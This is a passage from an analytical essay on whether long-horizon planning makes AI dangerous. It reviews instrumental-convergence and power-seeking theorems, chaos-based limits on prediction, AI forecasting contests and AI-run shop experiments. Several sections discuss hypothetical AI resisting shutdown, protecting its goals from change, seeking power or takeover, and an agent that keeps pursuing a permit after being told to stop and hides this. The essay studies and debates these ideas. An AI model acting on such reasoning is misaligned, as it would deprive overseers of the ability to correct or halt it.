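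Poor value estimates would explain these habits. AlphaZero could judge an unfinished game because it had learnt from the results of millions of finished ones. An agent with a half-finished research plan has to judge for itself how promising the plan is. If it tends to favour whatever it has just written, it has no reason to try again, and its step-by-step work stops at the first acceptable draft. A short planning horizon could produce the same behaviour, since an agent that doesn't foresee where a dull idea leads won't discard it. Epoch's results fit both explanations.

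Training may widen the gap between the two kinds of work. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder, because people may disagree about whether the choice was good and may not know for months.

OpenAI's models also do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, according to an OpenAI post cited by Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures by converting scores on a different index into METR's units, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. People also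 disagree about what the gap means. An employee's request may be vague or depend on knowledge the model hasn't been given, and neither problem has much to do with planning.

### An outline and many quick steps

The agents in the Fermat project followed a long-range outline but decided most of the details shortly before they needed them. They proved about 2,700 theorems a day. NASA planned Apollo in a similar way, but it had no earlier Moon landing to work from, whereas the agents had Wiles's proof.

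Agents sometimes work without a finished proof to follow, as in recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. Checking along the way seems to help there too. Anthropic reports that many of its recent results developed alongside a partial version in Lean, which Claude appears to use to test its ideas before going further.

Agents therefore don't get through long tasks by full-horizon planning, at least in the projects whose developers have described them in detail. Those projects show that an agent can get through very long tasks with modest foresight if it can easily check whether each step worked. Ana could use such agents to write the software for her batteries, because tests would catch most of their mistakes within minutes. The agents would have much less of an advantage in choosing her factory site, because she can't test ten sites by building on each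 and seeing whether the company survives.

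## Would an AI with a long-range plan still seek intermediate advantages?

A long plan can consist largely of gathering advantages. Ana's ten-year plan, for example, begins with savings, a prototype and two patents. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accumulated useful results as they went, which is also compatible with following a long plan. Contrasting an AI that plans to the end with a person who collects useful positions along the way makes sense only if a complete plan would let the AI skip collecting them. One of the best-known arguments about AI risk implies that the AI would still have to collect them.

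### Different goals, same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and expected them in any system whose designers had not explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence* argument, which goes roughly like this:

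1. A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, because intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An AI that is still running can usually do more for its goal than one that someone has switched off, whether it wants to cure a disease or calculate digits of pi. Money, computing power and freedom of action are useful in the same way.
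3. An intelligent AI recognises this and chooses its actions accordingly.
4. Many AIs with very different final goals would therefore pursue the same instrumental goals.

The AI can take any of these steps without having worked out its whole task. It only needs to foresee that money will be useful. A complete plan would not remove the need for money, since an AI that had planned every stage of building a factory would still have to pay for it.

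The weak point in the argument that an AI would seek intermediate advantages is the assumption that it would pursue whatever is useful. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes advantages that would be useful to have from those that would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build up its resources first, because that would only delay the delivery.

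One reply is that a superintelligent AI could get rich at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's goals. That seems right for time and effort, but the risk of failure falls as an AI becomes more capable, whatever its goals.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They study an agent in a world with a finite number of situations. A *reward function* gives each situation a number, which is what the agent earns by being there. The agent's *power* in a situation is how well it could do from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

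power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the most reward the agent could collect starting from that situation, and R is the reward for already being there, which it can no longer affect. γ is the discount factor. The fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step.

Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one situation forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two situations and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. With three to choose from, its power is 3/4. Power in this sense means having good options, and an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anyone.

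The theorems concern what is best under "most" reward functions. For example, suppose an AI can end up running a factory, running a library or switched off, and can stay in whichever situation it reaches. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these situations, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, an AI maximizing long-run reward does best by avoiding the off switch. With a hundred lasting situations, being switched off would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

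Turner and colleagues prove that similar results hold much more widely. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many reward assignments favour the action with more options as favour the other.

In this model, where rewards are random, an agent that considers only the next reward is equally likely to go either way, however many options lie beyond. Agents tend to keep their options open, and so find intermediate advantages attractive, only when they look further ahead.

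The proofs assume that the agent sees its whole situation and always follows the best policy. No real AI does this in a complicated world, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to policies close to the best. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they caution that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

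### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall well short of showing what the argument for catastrophe requires, which is that AIs are likely to pursue some advantage so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI could likewise value power and still refuse to harm people for it.

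Thorstad also points out that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would make an AI that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. (It could still be a serious nuisance in an AI with modest aims.)

Another objection applies the same counting argument to a different case. Suppose engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a network of situations in which the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the outside world, so most reward functions favour going there. Either an AI would go, which gives engineers an easy way to make it harmless, or it would realise that counting one sheep is much like counting another, in which case the number of available situations is a poor guide to its behaviour.

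The second possibility seems much more likely. It is a real problem for the theorems but less of one for the informal argument, which doesn't rely on counting. An AI that wants to sell batteries has no reason to enter Dreamland or to let anyone switch it off, since it couldn't sell batteries in either state.

Thorstad's last objection is that what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the goals an AI will actually have. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not become more dangerous by gaining the options of blackmail and murder. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) responds that anyone who relies on this difficulty has to argue that it exists.

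### Predicting an AI whose goals are unknown

Even if an AI's goals were random, the argument for instrumental convergence would support only some of its usual conclusions. Gallow shows that such an AI, facing a single choice between two options, is equally likely to prefer either one. This is a weak test, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later choices, and here there are no later choices.

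Gallow finds a clearer tendency in sequences of choices. Suppose an AI sees a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. This tendency to keep its options open is the same whether the AI settles on a policy at the start and sticks to it, or decides each day after working out what it would choose later.

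However, having more choices doesn't always mean being safer or richer. In another of Gallow's games, the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. An AI with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. The game is contrived, since staying alive normally brings more choices, but it shows that the tendency depends on the situation.

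*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original argument. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if an agent in the first could produce every result available from the second, with the same probabilities, and other results as well. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get there.

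Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a surviving agent can generally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information also counts, since an agent can always ignore it. Money is a less clear case, because it doesn't help with every goal.

Most real choices involve giving something up, and then there may be no answer to which position is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The better position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

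| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. Predicting how an AI will handle trade-offs between positions therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

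### The price of flexibility

General-purpose advantages are most useful to an agent that can't foresee what it will need. Suppose the government will subsidise one of three types of home battery, and Ana's factory is worth 1 if it makes the subsidised type and nothing otherwise. She can equip it for one type at no extra cost, or pay 0.2 for a production line that can make any of them.

| What Ana knows | Value of choosing one type now | Value of the adaptable line |
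|---|---|---|
| Which type the government will choose | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only that all three are equally likely | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Flexibility lowers the value of her factory by 0.2 if she knows the answer, but more than doubles it if she has no idea. She should choose a type now only if she is more than 80 per cent sure it is the right one.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is usually a detour for the same reason. In effect, an agent can take a longer route that keeps three destinations open or a more direct one that leads to only two of them. The longer route gives it more power by their measure (3/4 versus 2/3), but is better only if the agent prefers the destination that the direct route misses, which happens one time in three.

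An AI with a more complete plan may seek less general power, but only if the extra planning improves its predictions. Ana could work out a complete policy today, covering everything the government might do, and it would still begin with buying the adaptable line. She could do without the line only if she knew what the government would choose.

Even perfect foresight removes only some of the need for general advantages. Suppose Ana plans to build a battery factory that costs 10 million whichever type of battery it makes. With perfect foresight, she wouldn't need a reserve against surprises, but she would still need to raise the 10 million.

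A longer planning horizon can also make flexibility more attractive, because a lasting advantage has more chances to be useful. Suppose the government chooses again every two years, five times in total, and the adaptable line still costs 0.2 once. The line is now worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. To do better without it, Ana would need to predict each choice with more than 96 per cent accuracy, even if she could re-equip the factory for free each time.

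More capable agents may also benefit more from the same position. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five possible destinations. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, the starting position is worth 0.5 to an agent that moves at random, 0.75 to one that can reach three of the destinations, and 0.83 to one that can reach all five. A good planner might therefore give up more for access to those destinations than a poor one would.

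An agent that predicts better has less need for reserves, but one that plans further ahead or is more capable can gain more from lasting advantages. An advanced AI would probably have all three traits, so whether it sought more general power than a less capable agent would depend on the task.

### What rivals change

Competition can make flexibility worthwhile even when the target is certain. Suppose Ana knows which battery the government will choose, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will buy up the parts she needs. Choosing that type now is worth only 0.7, while the adaptable line is still worth 0.8 if it can use other parts. She should buy the adaptable line whenever the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to block her.

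But seeking power also has more drawbacks when there are rivals. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about AIs in a world like today's, with many competing agents, where nobody can hope to get close to absolute power and pursuing power is risky. It predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with such power. This fits Carlsmith's view that the classic argument for catastrophe depends heavily on takeover being very easy for some AIs.

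An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each go along with any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, each can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it. Even then, an AI might not need to take control of everything. A business owner, for example, can secure her supply of parts with a contract, without ruining her rival.

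### Wanting money for its own sake

If a person and an AI both spend ten years gathering money to build a factory, it may be hard to tell their motives apart until the money stops being useful. An AI that valued money only as a means would then stop collecting it. It would also give the money up for even a slightly better chance of success, as AlphaZero sacrifices a queen when that makes a win more likely. The person may by then have come to enjoy being rich for its own sake.

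But AI systems can also come to treat means as ends. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would do this, because any of them can explain why it would be a mistake. That is some reassurance, but being able to explain a mistake doesn't always prevent it, since many people can explain why money isn't everything and still keep accumulating it.

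An AI that wants money only as a means to a goal may still want a lot of it. If the goal is to sell 100,000 batteries, the AI may reach a point where more money adds almost nothing. An AI trying to sell as many batteries as possible may never reach that point, so it might keep seeking money long after a person who simply likes money would be satisfied.

The more durable difference may be what else an agent wants. Most people don't seek world domination, and Thorstad suggests this is partly because they find it unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. Tarsney mentions the appeal of a quiet, carefree, private life, which a bid for power would usually spoil. People can understand that power would be useful in thirty years and still prefer to spend the evening with their children. An AI might learn similar restraints from training, but it wouldn't acquire them just by planning further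 ahead.

People also let their goals change. Ana might decide at forty that she would rather teach chemistry, and feel no need to protect the battery company from her new interests. Omohundro expects almost all advanced AI systems to resist such a change, because an AI with new goals would stop working towards its old ones. Gallow finds support for this in many simple cases, and rates goal preservation the most plausible of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a perfectly rational AI could give up its goals as readily as Ana might.

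## How much does looking further ahead help in an unpredictable world?

An AI could care about what happens in 2060 and plan for it, yet gain very little, because nobody can predict the effects of most of today's actions that far ahead. Barak and Edelman built their 2022 essay around this possibility, and the essay is probably the best-developed case against the strategic claim. They accept that future AI will process information far better than people do, and that somebody may build an AI that pursues strategies lasting years. But they doubt that its strategies would be much better than those of people with ordinary AI tools.

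### Two kinds of goal and two rival firms

The essay sorts goals largely by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even if the bridge will stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before construction. Maximizing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. For Ana, writing the battery's software is a short-term goal and choosing the factory site is a long-term one.

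Research fits the division less neatly. Other people can judge each paper on its own, but it can take years to learn whether the larger method will succeed. The mathematician Richard Hamilton worked for years on an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, and it was far from obvious that the approach would work before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

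Barak and Edelman point out that by the time an AI like those in takeover stories exists, people will have powerful AI engineers and analysts that pursue only short-term goals. The stories usually set the AI against people as they are today. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. In their view, humanity loses control only if AIs with long-term goals completely outclass the alternatives in several important fields.

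AI assistance does help people with at least one relevant skill, forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasters, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

Chess is a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could consistently beat an engine alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer added anything. A human chief executive might likewise stop adding anything to the firm.

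That firm may also struggle to tell its short-term AIs exactly what to do. An instruction like "Stop anyone breaking into our computers" is hard to make precise, because a proof that a program is secure assumes that the hardware behaves as expected, and an attacker may exploit the hardware instead. Software is a fairly easy case, since defenders can at least test each repair. Specifying what would count as protection against every engineered disease is much harder.

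The AI-run firm could change how companies work even if it won only narrowly. If handing strategy to an AI raised profits by even a few per cent, competitors might feel they had to do the same. But customers and regulators may prefer to deal with people, which would be an advantage for a company like Ana's that needs permits.

### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman describe two ways a company could use AI for strategy. An *AI adviser* suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An *AI chief executive* follows a strategy that nobody can summarise and that works only if the company sticks with it to the end. Such a strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies.

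They think the AI adviser could be useful but see little evidence for the AI chief executive. Unlike in chess, where the tree contains every legal reply, a business rival may do something that isn't in the tree. The more a strategy depends on particular replies, the less it is worth when that happens. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI blindly when people struggle to agree on how well human chief executives have done.

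An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition, without an elaborate search tree. The essay can't rule this out but finds no support for it in the successes of deep learning. That seems too strong, because AlphaZero owed much of its success to its value estimate, which is a kind of intuition. A fairer objection is that AlphaZero learnt from millions of finished games, whereas a company can't replay its last decade.

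It may also be hard to keep an AI in a purely advisory role. If the adviser is right nearly every time it disagrees with the chief executive, the chief executive will probably stop overruling it. The AI would then be running the company in practice, even though the board never voted for that.

Barak and Edelman also suggest that engineers could extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term AI. Ideas from AlphaZero helped improve the chess program Stockfish, which later overtook programs of AlphaZero's type. Checking an answer is also easier than finding one. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists decades to develop, and Lean recently checked the agents' Fermat proof.

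This works best for engineering and mathematics. By the essay's own definition, nobody can check a ten-year strategy before carrying it out, so an extracted part that produced such strategies would be no easier to trust than the original. (The essay also argues that AI trained on short tasks is unlikely to develop far-reaching goals, but that depends on how training works and not on how predictable the world is.)

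### A thousand times more precise, twenty days further

The essay's central claim is that intelligence helps less and less the further ahead one looks. It uses weather forecasting as its model, where small errors about today's conditions grow until the forecast is useless.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches a certain size. Better instruments now make the starting error a thousand times smaller. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after about 20 days the error is back where it started. In general,

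extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 40 days, and every further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. The two-day figure is only an illustration, but the real atmosphere has a similar limit. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, nobody can predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead.

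Errors can grow even faster in a pinball machine. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

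Past the limit of what can be predicted, a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as predicting the average rainfall for the month. Barak and Edelman cite advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to skip questions that are very easy or hopelessly hard and focus on those in between. They expect AI's advantage to lie in this middle range.

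That range depends heavily on the doubling time. If errors about an industry double every two years, the same thousandfold improvement extends useful prediction by 20 years. Nobody has reliable doubling times for the things Ana cares about, such as battery prices or election results, and they probably differ a great deal.

The middle range can also be where extra intelligence matters most. Suppose one forecaster can make useful predictions up to 10 days ahead and a better one up to 30. Both do well at 5 days and both are guessing at 40, but at 20 days only the better one can still make useful predictions. At longer ranges the advantage shrinks, though it may shrink only gradually where some patterns are very hard to find.

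The value of a small advantage depends on how often an agent can use it. An agent with a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet comes out ahead about 98 per cent of the time over 10,000 independent bets, but only about 53 per cent of the time over 11. A trading firm makes thousands of decisions a week, while Ana chooses a factory site once. Most long-range strategic decisions are also rare, which supports the essay.

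### Growth is not weather

Weather keeps returning to the same range of temperatures and pressures, so the effect of today's conditions eventually averages out. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries, and a small lead can grow with them. If two companies start out equal and one grows by 15 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent, the first will be nearly two and a half times as large after 20 years, and its managers could achieve this without foreseeing anything beyond the next year.

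Barak and Edelman could answer that steady trends are easy to predict, so an AI would have little advantage in seeing them. Ana can see without a superintelligence that batteries have been getting cheaper, but she might need help choosing investments that let her grow faster than the trend.

People have had some success at predicting technology years ahead. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the forecast's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, while most of its political and cultural predictions did not. One forecast is weak evidence, but this one suggests that a planner's useful horizon may be several times longer in some areas, such as technology, than in others, such as politics.

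### Catching the ball

Skilled pinball players can score very high without predicting 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them, so it spends little time among the bumpers. One reader argues in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that this refutes the claim that chaos limits what an intelligent agent can achieve. Fast reactions, good predictions and powerful actions can partly replace one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is also chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place without predicting it far ahead.

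The economists Millner and Heyen studied the same trade-off mathematically in *Prediction* (2021). In their model, a decision-maker keeps adjusting to a changing environment and receives new forecasts along the way. Good short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, and can matter more even when adjusting is costly. The American Economic Association contrasts this with a farmer who needs a good long-range forecast when choosing a crop, because it's too late to switch if the rain fails two months later.

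Ana is in both positions, because she can change her prices every week but can't move the factory. She can also remove some of the uncertainty herself. For example, if she signs a ten-year contract for lithium at a fixed price, she has much less reason to predict the price. A reader similarly argues in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

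Steering is a good answer to the idea that chaos makes advanced AI harmless, but it is also consistent with much of what Barak and Edelman say about "three-dimensional chess". A player who keeps catching the ball wins by repeatedly controlling what happens in the next second. An AI that gained power this way would fit the strategic claim but not the computational one.

An AI might also not need long-range strategy if it can act quickly. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very good at hacking, which they class as short-term work, and unpredictable events have little time to disrupt an attack that succeeds within days. For protection, they rely on people having equally capable AI defenders, which returns the argument to the contest between the two firms.

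### What Swedish test scores show

The essay's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where young men had to take a cognitive ability test for the army. Researchers later compared the scores of men in different occupations. A score of 1 in this table is one standard deviation above the average for all men, or higher than about 84 per cent of them.

| Occupation | Average score | Average yearly pay (thousand kronor) |
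|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The jobs that require planning furthest ahead pay well, but the people in them score lower than doctors on tests of cognitive ability. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would choose chief executives from the top 0.1 per cent, who score about 3 standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies would all pass over cleverer candidates when they pay chief executives so much.

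But averages like these can be low even when ability matters. Suppose companies judge candidates on 12 independent and equally important traits, such as intelligence, stamina, charm and early-career luck. A person whose total is 3 standard deviations above average will typically be only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average on each trait, which is almost exactly the score of large-company chief executives. Intelligence would then account for only a twelfth of the differences between candidates' totals, but more of it would always help. Scores in the table also rise with company size, which is hard to explain if ability makes no difference.

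More detailed studies have mixed results. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2016) examined the cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height of Swedish chief executives at 18. For each typical large-company chief executive, more than a hundred managers scored higher on these traits. The traits explained only about a tenth of such a chief executive's extra pay. In another version of the study, they found that chief executives' pay rose steadily with the traits, though the correlation was fairly low. They conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) summarises a study of 59,000 Swedish men in which ability rose with pay but levelled off among the highest earners.

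All these people had to compete for their jobs, unlike most kings and queens, so their scores partly reflect how employers choose. In *History's Masters*, the economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs and found that states did better under more able rulers. This is more direct evidence that ability helps with long-range decisions, although ruling a medieval kingdom is very different from running a battery company.

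None of the studies can show what happens far beyond the human range. If a human chief executive needs charm and stamina as well as intelligence, boards have to compromise among these traits, but an AI's developers might not.

### How good AI is at predicting events

Forecasting contests test the essay's claim more directly, because they compare AI with people on the same questions. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly sets a team of the best AI systems against a team of its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's score relative to the professionals, where zero means they did equally well:

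| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, which was open to the public. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

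Results from ForecastBench, a separate test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. One system ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

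Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with an old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus results are more convincing because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

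The most important question here is whether the gap between AI and people changes as questions reach further into the future, and the evidence on this is very thin. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly the shortest-range ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI's accuracy extends to vaguer, long-range questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but wants researchers to find out how quickly that success fades on other kinds.

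Two results hint at diminishing returns. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Once a market has pooled what people know, extra skill may add very little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts in the relevant fields on 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so specialist knowledge gave no clear advantage in forecasts up to three years ahead. But both groups were human, and an AI might find patterns that neither did.

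A planner also needs more than the ability to match the best human forecasters. These questions are about what will happen, while Ana needs to know what will happen if she builds in one city instead of another. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the main remaining challenges.

### Running a shop

Experiments in which AI runs a business come closer to the chief executive's job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee over months of simulated time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with slightly less than $500. Every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading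 a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and seldom recovered.

Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a record at the time, but the company estimated that a good player could make about $63,000.

Real customers were harder to deal with. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15. The shop lost money. In a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop had few loss-making weeks, though staff could still talk the AI into bad deals.

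These experiments show weak management, but they don't show that long-range strategy has little value. Forgetting an order or selling below cost is a failure in day-to-day work, and a shop that fails at that never gets to test its ten-year plan. The models are also several generations old.

*Strategic foresight* means judging which ventures will succeed before anyone can know. According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), earlier studies show that language models can outperform people at structured strategic reasoning, but leave open whether they can do so under real uncertainty. The paper also warns that relying on AI replaces the varied mistakes of individuals with systematic ones. If ten managers each misjudge a market in a different way, their errors may partly cancel out, whereas ten copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

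### The essay four years on

Barak and Edelman's most practical prediction, that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, has held so far. Agents have written compilers and helped formalise famous proofs, while AI shopkeepers needed close supervision and recent models still fell short of Epoch AI's standards for planning research. Barak and Edelman also predicted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields. That looks sound too, though they expected it to take decades, and in parts of software and mathematics it took about four years.

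The essay's assessment of reinforcement learning has held up less well. Barak and Edelman wrote that the method had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train reasoning models, which has widened the range of work AI can do. They also expected AI to be most useful at "not-too-long" horizons, and that can still be right even if the upper limit of that range keeps rising.

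The claim that returns diminish at the longest horizons remains plausible but mostly untested. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which should address the complaint about the old baseline. But a question about 2036 will still take ten years to resolve.

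## Does the ability to plan far ahead bring far-reaching goals?

Barak and Edelman's contest between two firms threatens human control only if the AI in charge has long-term goals of its own. Being good at planning doesn't obviously give an AI such goals. A forecasting program can predict battery prices in 2036 without caring what they turn out to be. But an AI that carries a project through ten years of setbacks has to keep pursuing the result, which may amount to wanting it.

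### Returning to the same target

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), makes this case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Large projects keep going wrong in unforeseen ways. An AI that switched to a new target after every setback would seldom finish such a project, so an AI that does finish must keep returning to the same target.

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and past many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent plays. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples, people might begin to wonder whether it did.

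In 2023, some people found it reassuring that AI showed little sign of wanting anything. AI was also poor at long engineering projects, and Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. He therefore expected AI to start wanting things as it got better at long projects, though both the skill and the wanting are matters of degree.

The argument doesn't need full-horizon planning, and may even depend on its being impossible. In a programme of biology experiments, for example, a surprising result may call for a new theory, and nobody can work out a theory in advance for every possible surprise. Because the steps can't all be fixed beforehand, something else has to hold the project together, and Soares thinks the aim does this.

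Soares adds, with less argument, that this aim need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but by making them want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. When people invented contraception, it became clear that having descendants had never quite been their aim. An AI could similarly end up with a mix of aims that merely correlated with success in training. If it is also very good at getting round obstacles, it may treat an attempt to switch it off as one of them.

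### Whose goal is it?

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to get a permit for her factory. When the council refuses, the agent finds another site, and when the landowner there backs out, it finds a third. The agent wants the permit, in Soares's sense of the word.

Ana then decides to build abroad and tells the agent to stop. If it was pursuing the permit only because she asked, it stops, but if getting the permit was its goal regardless of what she asked, it has a reason to carry on and perhaps to hide that from her.

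Critics object that Soares's definition covers both agents, although only the second is alarming. An AI that is good at working out how to get X will find ways around the obstacles to X, but it will do the same for Y if someone asks for Y, so people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the AI having a want that people can't control or easily discover by testing.

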